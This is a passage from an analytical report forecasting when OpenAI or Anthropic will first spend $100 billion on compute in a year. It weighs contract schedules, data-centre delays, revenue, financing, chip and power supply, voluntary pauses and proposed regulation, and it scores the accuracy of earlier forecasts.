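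This check is rough because cash payments and receipts don't exactly match the year's costs and revenue. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, attributes the burn mainly to compute purchases and hardware development, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device. Spending on the device would lower compute's share. Still, the result is close to the $96 billion to $100 billion estimated from OpenAI's capacity target and five-year budget together, and it uses neither of them.

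### Anthropic's schedule

Anthropic's filing is the only public document that divides either company's commitments by date. The 2 November 2026 version listed $895.4 billion, of which about $447.5 billion fell before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Eight days later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion. The middle row and the averages come from the new schedule, given in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

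| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The filing doesn't assign amounts to individual calendar years. If the commitments grow at a steady rate from October 2026 to the end of 2030, they have to grow about 26% a year to match the first two rows. That gives about $75 billion in 2027, $94 billion in 2028, $118 billion in 2029 and $148 billion in 2030, so Anthropic would first pass $100 billion in 2029 on signed commitments alone.

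Anthropic will almost certainly sign more contracts before then. The total also leaves out compute arrangements without fixed dollar amounts, which Anthropic expects to cost another $150 billion to $175 billion as suppliers deliver the capacity. Google-designed chips account for $125 billion to $150 billion of that, from 2028 through 2031. Spread evenly, that spending would add $31 billion to $38 billion a year and bring the 2028 total to at least $125 billion. Deliveries will probably start slowly, but half that yearly amount would still bring the 2028 total to about $110 billion.

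To reach $100 billion in 2027, Anthropic would have to spend another $25 billion. Long-term capacity is ordered 12 to 18 months ahead, and Anthropic had already ordered most of what it will receive before the end of 2027. The extra spending would therefore have to come largely from short-term rentals or from buying more than the contract minimums. This is plausible, because the company paid $5.0 billion for short-term compute in a single quarter.

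The rent for Colossus is the largest uncertainty. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion came from arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions, so the schedule may already include rent owed to SpaceX beyond the notice period. If it does, leaving at the first opportunity in 2027 would lower the year's bill by roughly $20 billion, to about $55 billion. If it doesn't, staying all year would raise it by a similar amount, to about $95 billion.

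Capacity figures also suggest that Anthropic will spend less than $100 billion on compute in 2027. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, cites 5 gigawatts of demand from Anthropic through the chip supplier Broadcom in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028. Anthropic's third-quarter bill would pay for about 4 gigawatts at $10 billion per gigawatt. If Anthropic starts 2027 with that much and adds the 5 gigawatts from Broadcom over the year, it averages 6.2 gigawatts. That would cost $55 billion at the price Anthropic paid around the end of 2025 and $88 billion at OpenAI's price. Capacity from other suppliers would raise both figures. 22V Research warns that its timing could be imprecise.

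The $75 billion is probably a low estimate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company plans its commitments around a scenario near the 10th percentile of expected growth, so that it can still pay if demand falls short. Kahn notes that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If growth is near the middle of Anthropic's range, the company will want more compute than it has promised to buy. According to the filing, it has also underestimated its needs before.

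### How far plans slip

Data centres often open late. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year because a developer had fallen behind on a site. The customer agreed to later delivery dates and a later end to the contract, so the contract's total value didn't change, as in the worked example. A month later, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some of the data centres it was building for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle replied that none of the sites it needed to meet its contracts was late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned.

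Delays of this size could decide whether OpenAI crosses $100 billion in 2027. The table assumes that OpenAI has 5.5 gigawatts on 1 January 2027, pays $14.2 billion per gigawatt-year, and receives the capacity due after that date either on time, three months late or six months late.

| Capacity planned for the end of 2027 | 2027 bill, on time | Three months late | Six months late |
|---|---|---|---|
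| 12 gigawatts | $118 billion | $99 billion | $87 billion |
| 8.4 gigawatts | $97 billion | $88 billion | $83 billion |

Under the faster plan, a three-month delay is enough to bring the year's bill below $100 billion. A delay reduces spending by less if the developer rents short-term capacity in the meantime, as Anthropic did when it ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Companies also change how much they plan to buy, and in 2026 they mostly raised their plans. In late 2025, Anthropic told investors that it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029, according to Parekh. That averages $45 billion a year if it covers 2026 through 2029. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed to $70.7 billion for a single year. In February, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion of cash in 2026, and it now expects to burn $45 billion.

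OpenAI has also lowered its plans. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. In February 2026, the company set a target of $600 billion, an average of $120 billion a year. The two figures cover different periods, so the real cut was probably smaller than it looks. OpenAI reversed it five months later.

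OpenAI could reach $100 billion in 2028 even with much longer delays. On the slower plan, with 8.4 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and steady growth afterwards, it would still spend about $120 billion in 2028 if every addition came six months late. If every addition came a full year late, it would spend $97 billion.

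## Testing the projections against money, demand, chips and power

OpenAI's plans point to compute spending of $80 billion to $100 billion in 2027, and Anthropic has signed for about $75 billion. Both are close enough to $100 billion that weak sales, a failed fundraising or, most likely, late data centres could keep either company from reaching it that year. Falling short again in 2028 would take a much bigger setback, probably customers and investors cutting back at the same time.

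### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion in January 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to You and Bye. These totals mix two accounting methods. When a customer buys a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only the share it receives. Anthropic's revenue therefore looks somewhat larger than it would under OpenAI's method, and its compute spending looks smaller relative to its revenue.

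Revenue has to cover staff, marketing and other costs as well as compute. Compute was 55% of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026, and it is probably a little over 60% of OpenAI's total outlay this year. At 60%, a developer with a $100 billion compute bill has total costs of about $167 billion, so

outside money needed = $167 billion − revenue

The table applies this to several ratios of compute spending to revenue. OpenAI's 2025 ratio uses revenue of $13.07 billion, from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

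| Compute as a share of revenue | Where the ratio comes from | Revenue that goes with a $100 billion bill | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $208 billion | None |
| 58% | Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $172 billion | None |
| 87% | OpenAI's forecasts for 2027, with compute at $91 billion | $115 billion | $52 billion |
| 122% | OpenAI, 2025 | $82 billion | $85 billion |
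| 143% | OpenAI, expected for 2026 | $70 billion | $97 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. For revenue to total $172 billion in 2027, it would have to grow by about 29% in every quarter after that. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects that growth picked up again in the fourth.

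Suppose instead that revenue keeps rising by the same $5.4 billion every quarter, which would be a sharp slowdown in percentage terms. Anthropic would still take in about $143 billion in 2027. At the third quarter's ratio, that supports a compute bill of $83 billion. Anthropic could spend $100 billion anyway by letting compute rise to 70% of revenue, and it would then need about $23 billion from its reserves or from investors. (Some of its expenses, such as share-based pay, use no cash, so the true gap would be smaller.)

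OpenAI expects revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027 while it burns $40 billion of cash, which implies total spending of about $145 billion. If $91 billion of that goes on compute, other costs come to $54 billion. With the same revenue and other costs, spending $100 billion on compute would raise the burn to $49 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, the burn would be $84 billion, and OpenAI would have to raise the extra $35 billion.

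One good reason to expect slower growth, given by You and Bye, is that the recent surge in revenue may be a one-off. It came after AI coding agents became much more useful, around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue similarly grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and then threefold in 2024. There are already hints of a slowdown in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rate, which nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, but took around four months to double again.

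A slowdown like OpenAI's in 2024 would not stop Anthropic from passing $100 billion of compute spending, because it needs only 2.75-fold annual growth to do so at the third quarter's ratio. You and Bye also argue that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt existing ones. That argument is fairly strong for 2027 but has little bearing on 2030.

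Weak sales also take time to reduce the compute bill. Kahn points out that Anthropic's payments are fixed while its customers are free to leave, so a fall in demand would squeeze its margins first. If demand dropped in the spring of 2027, Anthropic would still owe most of the $75 billion it has signed for. But it would cut short-term rentals and purchases above its contract minimums, and it would need $25 billion of those to reach $100 billion. Disappointing revenue could therefore easily keep its spending below $100 billion in 2027. Existing commitments for 2028 already come to about $94 billion, so spending would stay below $100 billion that year only if sales were weak for long enough that Anthropic turned down new capacity.

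### The case that investors will pay

Developers and their suppliers need money long before customers pay them. In the August 2026 case study that describes Anthropic's leased chips, Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The argument has four premises, and the evidence for the last is much weaker than for the others.

A developer that can credibly promise to pay rent doesn't need the purchase price of its hardware. Lenders committed $34.5 billion based on Anthropic's lease payments. They pay out the money in about 16 stages as racks of chips arrive, with around $24 billion due to be released by the summer of 2027, so the amount lent never far exceeds the value of the equipment they could seize. They agreed to much of this in early 2026, before a jump in revenue made Anthropic a far stronger borrower.

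Epoch AI next assumes that suppliers will make a developer's promise to pay more credible by sharing the losses if the developer stops paying. Broadcom accepted a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more on the debt that Broadcom doesn't back, partly because that debt also ranks last for repayment. On $30 billion, the extra interest would cost about $0.8 billion a year, which a company with Anthropic's revenue could afford. But lenders charged that rate on only $4.5 billion of unprotected debt, and nobody knows whether they would have lent another $30 billion on the same terms.

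The arrangement also has to be repeatable. Five project companies raised $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic, and Google backed the rent. Even with that backing, the debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, pays 7.75%. Epoch AI suspects that lenders worried about construction delays and the conditions attached to Google's backing.

Finally, the method has to work at a much larger scale. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone describe the $34.5 billion deal as the first in a programme of more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. At the same cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require close to $700 billion of loans, and Broadcom would have to cover up to $580 billion of losses. Lenders seem unlikely to trust a promise that large from a company whose own sales depend on AI,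 because in a slump Anthropic's payments, the resale value of the racks and Broadcom's profits would all fall at once.

Spending $100 billion in a single year requires much less than that. If OpenAI adds 2.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2027, its compute bill would reach about $97 billion. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the hardware and buildings for that capacity would cost roughly $110 billion. If it adds 6.5 gigawatts, they would cost about $250 billion. Large cloud companies will pay for much of this from their own profits and borrowing. Axios cites estimates that the biggest technology companies will spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2027, up from $700 billion in 2026.

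### The case that money is running short

Some people in the industry think capital is already the tightest limit. The Information argues this when introducing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three AI cloud companies. It cites a McKinsey forecast that demand for data centres could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost approaching $7 trillion. That may well be more than investors will provide, but the figure covers the whole industry over several years. Smaller cloud companies also borrow on worse terms than Google or Microsoft, so money could be scarce for them and still be available to the one developer closest to spending $100 billion a year on compute.

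The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 is more worrying, because it came after Epoch AI's case study. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes hit seven-month lows on 19 November. Lower share prices don't change what a developer owes under its contracts, but they make it more expensive to raise money by selling new shares, and they may make cloud companies' shareholders less patient with spending on data centres.

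Anthropic went public during that market fall, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Two days before trading began, it still expected a price between $70 and $78. Despite the weak market, the shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, according to Stan. The company was then worth $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

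Dina puts the amount raised at more than $100 billion. The banks that sold the shares had an option to sell 15% more, but even that would raise the $81.3 billion to about $93 billion, so the two figures may cover different things. The lower figure is safer to use. Nolan reported that Anthropic already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September. Adding the company's share of the $81.3 billion brings the total to about $225 billion, nearly ten times the $23 billion gap in the slow-growth example above. Anthropic could therefore pay a $100 billion compute bill in 2027.

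It is less clear whether Anthropic would want to. Earlier in 2026 it warned investors that later quarters might not stay profitable as compute commitments came due, according to Augment Pulse, and it did make an operating loss in the third quarter. A company that has just sold shares to the public may hesitate to run much larger losses, though Anthropic has so far tried to save money mostly by replacing expensive compute with cheaper compute.

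OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its expected cash burn for 2026 has risen by about 80% since February, to $45 billion. 金融界's *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026) describes the increase as a test of its plans for compute, hardware and fundraising. Dina reports that OpenAI is struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has extended the deadline for investors. Borrowing is also expensive because no major rating agency has rated its credit. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a lower valuation unless sentiment improves quickly.

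The $20 billion round would cover only half of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027. In July, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, the $85 billion it now expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. OpenAI would have to raise more in each of those years than the $20 billion it is having trouble raising now.

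In a worst case, OpenAI would raise nothing from 2027 onward, have no cash left over and spend 62.5% of its revenue on compute, the same share that compute seems to make up of its total spending in 2026. With $105 billion of revenue in 2027, it would spend $66 billion on compute that year, and it would pass $100 billion in 2028 if revenue grew by 52%. With only $70 billion of revenue in 2027, it would need revenue to grow 2.3-fold in 2028 to pass $100 billion. So a shortage of outside money could certainly keep OpenAI's compute spending below $100 billion in 2027, but it would probably stay below that in 2028 only if sales were disappointing too.

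If a wider crash froze lending in early 2027, it would mostly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028. Developers and suppliers order long-term capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so they have already paid for or borrowed against much of the capacity due in 2027. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook quoted by Axios, expects 2028 to 2030 to be the revealing years, because much more capacity comes online then and has to bring in enough revenue to cover its cost.

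### Running out of other people's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the supply of AI chips, which they can do only by taking a larger share of that supply. In Epoch AI's example, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow fourfold a year against threefold for the world as a whole, so after *t* years their share is

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

That gives the two companies a share of 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 84% after five. Their share would reach 100% after about five and a half years, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the whole industry.

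The 20% share for OpenAI and Anthropic is a reasonable starting point for the end of 2025, though it depends on how long chips take to start running after they leave the factory. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the two companies had about 18% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the share was about 24%. The shorter delay looks closer to the truth, because CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed around three months to install hardware, and by late that year it was doing so within weeks.

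Growth need not slow after the limit, but sustaining it would be extremely expensive. If the industry had to quadruple its output of computing power every year, and chips gave 30% more performance per dollar each year, spending would have to roughly triple annually (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $10 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this would be affordable only if economic growth accelerated dramatically.

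None of this is likely to affect the first $100 billion year. If OpenAI's capacity quadruples again, its expected $50 billion of spending in 2026 will pay for an average of about 3.8 million H100-equivalents. With 30% better performance per dollar, $100 billion would pay for about 10 million in 2027. If the world total keeps tripling each year, that would be about 11% of the average number of H100-equivalents running worldwide in 2027, slightly more than OpenAI's share in 2025. Even if the world total only doubled in both 2026 and 2027, OpenAI would need about 21%.

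The two companies can't count on getting everyone else's chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute and use much of it themselves. If other users keep half of the world total, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share can't grow past 50%, which it reaches in early 2029, a little over three years into Epoch AI's example. This limit would affect a first crossing only if something else had already delayed the crossing past 2028.

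### Chips and memory

A chip shortage can make a developer reach a spending threshold later or sooner, because it reduces how much computing the developer can get but also raises the price. Which effect is larger depends on the developer's contracts. A developer that buys at fixed prices and receives 10% fewer chips than planned spends about 10% less. One that has to find replacements at short notice can easily spend more than it planned, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

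OpenAI is closer to the first case because most of its plans are tied up in long contracts. A shortage that held back a tenth of its chips would cut its spending in a $105 billion year to about $95 billion. The same shortage could make Anthropic reach $100 billion sooner, if it was willing to pay higher prices.

Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips by early 2026, so a 50% rise in memory prices would raise component costs by nearly a third. Manufacturers with strong demand would pass on at least some of that increase, and higher server prices have already led some operators to delay new sites. But the computing power of newly sold AI chips has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. In late November, The Information reported unsold servers, which suggests that chips had become easier to get by the end of 2026.

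A Stanford course page that draws on Epoch AI's estimates gives more pessimistic growth rates of 45% a year for chip production, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy capacity, against 310% for compute demand. It uses the slowest supply rate, 15%, as the growth rate of usable compute. That is too low for the recent past, since the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Compute can grow faster than energy capacity because each new chip does more work than the one before and AI companies can take a growing share of the electricity supply. But the page is right that a shortage of one input can hold up all the others, and probably also right that this input is energy.

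### Construction and power connections

OpenAI could spend $100 billion on compute in 2027 with far less new capacity than it says it wants. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Growing from 5.5 gigawatts at the start of that year to 12 by December would mean adding 6.5. OpenAI added 0.4 gigawatts in 2024 and 1.3 in 2025, and will have added about 3.6 in 2026 if outside forecasts are right.

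At the price OpenAI paid per gigawatt in 2025, $100 billion would pay for an average of about 7 gigawatts over a year. If capacity grows at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI can reach that average by starting the year with 5.5 gigawatts and adding 3.3, slightly less than it is adding in 2026. This is the best physical argument for spending to reach $100 billion in 2027, because it requires no faster construction than the industry has already managed.

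However, the result depends heavily on how much capacity OpenAI has at the start of 2027. It has to add only 2.2 gigawatts if it starts the year with 6, but 4.6 if it starts with 5. If a building opens in March instead of December, OpenAI loses three months of spending in 2027 and can make that up only by opening other capacity sooner.

A delay at a single site would have little effect on annual spending. The five sites that Epoch AI describes for Anthropic range from 168 to 430 megawatts. If the largest opened six months late, that year's spending would fall by about $3 billion at OpenAI's price per gigawatt, or $2 billion at the price Anthropic was paying around the end of 2025. Using several developers in several power markets also keeps one contractor's problems from delaying every site. Problems that delay many sites at once, such as a shortage of electrical equipment or long waits for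 grid connections, are the greater risk.

Developers lack sites where a utility can deliver hundreds of megawatts by a particular date, and even a developer with plenty of money has to wait for one. The total amount of electricity isn't the problem, since seven gigawatts is less than 2% of average electricity use in the United States. Price isn't either, because electricity is only a small part of a data centre's yearly cost.

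Delays usually last months, though. A delay that long could keep OpenAI from reaching $100 billion in 2027. For no company to reach it in 2028, OpenAI's new capacity would have to arrive about a year late and Anthropic would also have to fall short.

### Deliberate restraint and new laws

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he says the main reasons were to improve alignment and to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September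 call to slow AI development.

The delay will have little effect on Anthropic's compute bill, because most of the bill is rent that Anthropic owes whether the chips are pretraining a large model, running experiments, serving customers or sitting idle. Research continued during the delay, so the chips were almost certainly used for other work.

Even if Anthropic could have cancelled all the chips set aside for the run, it would have saved little. The largest training run with a public estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, would have cost $1.3 billion to $2 billion at ordinary rents, or at most 2% of a $100 billion bill. The postponement also moves the work from 2026 into 2027, so if it changes either year's total, it should raise the 2027 total, which is the one that matters for when spending first reaches $100 billion.

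Lifland (2026) reaches a similar view of the delay's effect on capabilities in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Models built by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, suggest the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic's other voluntary steps concern how it uses its models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that improves capabilities. Lifland estimates that keeping such a rule in place would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. During the wait, researchers keep all their chips and can run the same experiments with the help of an older model.

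A law could do more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days and some control over the pace of frontier development. The government could also block the training or release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. Blocking a release would reduce inference spending on that model, but customers could keep using earlier ones.

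Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research and development, the only proposal here that would directly limit spending. If a law froze R&D compute at its 2026 level, OpenAI, which probably spends about half of its $50 billion on R&D, would have to triple its inference spending to $75 billion to reach a total of $100 billion. Anthropic spends nearly three-quarters of its compute spending on R&D, so its inference spending would have to grow almost ninefold. Such a cap could push the first $100 billion year past 2028.

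It is very unlikely to do so in time to affect 2027. Amodei calls the proposal an early outline, and legislators would have to pass a law, set the limits and start enforcing them within months. He also still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". Competition also discourages a slowdown. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October prospectus, Anthropic says it will lose to rivals unless AI can speed up its own research, and it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. The November delay shows that Anthropic will take some steps alone, but the steps it has chosen so far have not affected its compute contracts.

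### Which limit is most likely to decide the year

The ranking below starts with the limit most likely to determine whether the first $100 billion year is 2027 or a later one.

| Rank | Limit | Could it prevent a crossing in 2027? | Could it prevent one in 2028 as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late data centres and power connections | Yes, with a delay of about three months | Only with delays of about a year at both companies |
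| 2 | OpenAI's ability to raise cash | Yes, if Anthropic also falls short | Only together with weak revenue |
| 3 | Customer demand | Yes, mainly by limiting Anthropic's extra purchases | Yes, and it is the most likely cause |
| 4 | Shortages of chips or memory | Possibly, though higher prices would offset some of the effect | Unlikely |
| 5 | Voluntary restraint or new laws | Very unlikely | Possibly, through a cap on R&D compute |
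| 6 | The two companies' share of world compute | No | No |

Construction ranks above cash because ordinary delays of a few months can cut OpenAI's spending in a year by $15 billion, while a funding problem would have to be serious to do the same. Construction delays also affect both companies. Anthropic has enough money to get through a funding freeze, but it would still have to wait for new power connections.

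Demand ranks third for 2027 because contracts protect much of that year's spending, but it matters most for 2028. It is also the limit most likely to trigger others. If customers' spending stopped growing, lenders would doubt that the leases would be paid, OpenAI would find it harder to raise money, and both companies would sign fewer contracts for 2028. Rents would then fall, making the compute they still needed cheaper.

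## Setting probabilities, with the record of past forecasts

Past growth points to a first $100 billion year in 2027, while signed contracts and company plans more often point to 2028. Weighing them gives slightly better than even odds for 2027, a little over a third for 2028 and a small chance of a later year. These odds rest on judgement. Earlier forecasts of yearly bills and revenue were mostly too low, while forecasts of the cost of a single training run were about right or too high.

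### Forecasts of training runs and clusters

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. The report assumed that the compute for the largest model's final training run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would double roughly every two years after that.

Cotra's path was probably too high for 2025. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024, cost very roughly $400 million, and Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, guessed that no leading developer had yet done a substantially larger run. For 2026 the path gives $1.4 billion, which is within the rough estimate of $1.3 billion to $2 billion for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who misread the path as a forecast of a developer's total yearly compute spending would have expected the first $100 billion year in about 2038.

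In their 2024 paper *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Ben Cottier and colleagues counted electricity plus the share of the hardware's purchase price that a final training run uses up. This is an owner's cost, which is lower than rent. That cost had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and they projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. GPT-6 Astra needed the equivalent of about 660 million H100-hours. At $1.10 an hour, roughly what owning such chips costs, that is $0.7 billion. One more year of growth at the same rate would take the largest run to $1.7 billion, so the projection looks sound.

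Dario Amodei made a more aggressive forecast in a mid-2024 interview with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Amodei said that models then in training cost about $1 billion, and that models costing $10 billion or even $100 billion would follow in 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027. He didn't say whether he meant the cost of the computing in one run or the price of the cluster that does the training. The forecast was much too high for 2025, and on public estimates for 2026 as well, if he meant one run. It was close if he meant the cluster, since xAI's Colossus contained about $7 billion of hardware by March 2025.

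Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the largest training cluster would cost billions of dollars in 2024, tens of billions in 2026 and hundreds of billions in 2028, when it would draw about 10 gigawatts. He was right about 2024. For 2026 he forecast a cluster of about one gigawatt, and Epoch AI expected several sites of that size to open during the year, each costing $30 billion or more. His forecast for the whole industry was too low. He expected total AI investment to reach about $500 billion in 2026, and the four largest cloud and internet groups alone may spend $700 billion.

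The 2028 entry is a purchase price, not annual spending. At the price OpenAI paid per gigawatt in 2025, a developer using all of a 10-gigawatt cluster would pay about $142 billion a year.

### Forecasts of a year's bill

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, Dean (2025) forecast the leading developer's compute cost in each calendar year, which is almost exactly the quantity considered here. Dean expected the leader's computing power to grow 3.4-fold a year and computing power per dollar to grow about 1.4-fold, so spending would grow about 2.4-fold. This gives $6 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025, $40 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

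The 2025 figure matches what the press later reported for OpenAI. The 2026 figure is 20% below the $50 billion that OpenAI expects. (A second table in the same document has lower figures of $12.5 billion for 2025 and $30 billion for 2026, but its four quarters of 2027 add up to $120 billion.)

The second table also includes a chip count, which shows where the error came from. Dean forecast that the leader would use an average of 1 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. OpenAI averaged about 900,000 in 2025 and will average about 3.8 million in 2026 if its fleet quadruples again. Dean's forecast was therefore nearly right about the amount of computing but too low on the price. The table implies $0.86 per H100-equivalent-hour in 2026, while OpenAI's expected bill implies about $1.50.

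Dean's average for 2027 is 10.75 million H100-equivalents. They would cost $141 billion at $1.50 an hour, or $109 billion if chips improve by the usual 30%. Both figures are above $100 billion, but they depend on OpenAI getting nearly three times as many chips as in 2026, and it may not have enough power to run them.

The same document, by contrast, overestimated the size of training runs. It predicted that a run of 4 × 10^27 operations would finish in February 2026, about four times the largest public estimate for any model as late as December. Dean assumed that 40% of the leader's compute would go into such runs, but OpenAI evidently used much more of its compute for experiments and serving customers.

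An investor's schedule from November 2025 was far less accurate. The investor guessed when payments would fall due on $1.15 trillion of deals that OpenAI had announced with seven suppliers: $6 billion in 2025, $14 billion in 2026, $50 billion in 2027 and $112 billion in 2028. OpenAI's actual bill was about $16 billion in 2025, and the company now expects to spend $50 billion in 2026, a year earlier than scheduled.

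The schedule was a reasonable guess about spending under those contracts, but a bad guess about OpenAI's total compute spending, because it left out compute rented under older agreements and under any signed later. The $250 billion Microsoft deal, for example, was for purchases on top of existing ones. Anthropic's signed commitments of about $75 billion for 2027 also leave out later agreements, but that gap is smaller because so little time remains to order capacity for that year.

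Plans can also look more wrong than they were. 龙's *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI* reports, citing The Information, that by September 2026 Anthropic had announced deals worth up to $517 billion for at least 14.8 gigawatts. That is nearly three times the $180 billion it had planned in late 2025, but the deals run for about a decade, so they average about $52 billion a year, only a little more than the old plan did. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year are better evidence that it outgrew the plan.

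| Forecast | What it measured | Figure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Price of computing for one final run | $1 billion in 2025 | Probably about $0.4 billion |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Owner's cost of one final run | More than $1 billion by 2027 | About $0.7 billion in 2026, so on course |
| Amodei, 2024 | Cost of a model, not defined further | $10 billion or more in 2025 to 2027 | At most about $2 billion for one run by 2026 |
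| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Purchase price of the largest cluster | Tens of billions in 2026 | Probably about right |
| Dean, 2025 | Leading developer's yearly compute cost | $40 billion in 2026 | About $50 billion |
| Investor's schedule, 2025 | Payments on OpenAI's announced deals | $14 billion in 2026 | About $50 billion for the whole bill |

### Todd's scoring and the crowd forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated the pace of progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

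Most of the forecasts are about what models can do, but some are about revenue, which is the closest measure to compute spending that crowds of forecasters have estimated. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, respondents to an earlier survey underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue for 2025 by about half.

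A revenue forecast is a poor substitute for a compute forecast because the ratio of compute spending to revenue varies so much between developers. A forecasting platform that asked about compute spending directly would have to specify whether capital expenditure counts, since Amazon's had already passed $100 billion in 2025.

Todd also explains why some of the forecasts, including Todd's own, were wrong. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast about halfway between the faster trend and the older one, but progress stayed on the faster one. A forecast of compute spending that averages recent growth with a slowdown could be too low for the same reason.

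### What a run of low forecasts justifies

Contract schedules were 3.6 times too low for 2026, but that doesn't justify raising every estimate. Multiplying Anthropic's $75 billion for 2027 by 3.6 would give $270 billion, nearly twice what fourfold growth would produce and far more than the chips and power Anthropic has lined up could cost. The correction fails because the old schedule had a specific defect that the newer estimate mostly doesn't share.

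The superforecasters, AI 2027 and the investor all failed to foresee much the same thing, the surge in demand for AI agents in late 2025 and 2026. Ten forecasts that were wrong because of one surprise are closer to one observation than to ten. Estimates made in December 2026 also start from the higher bills already, so raising them again because those bills were a surprise would count the surprise twice.

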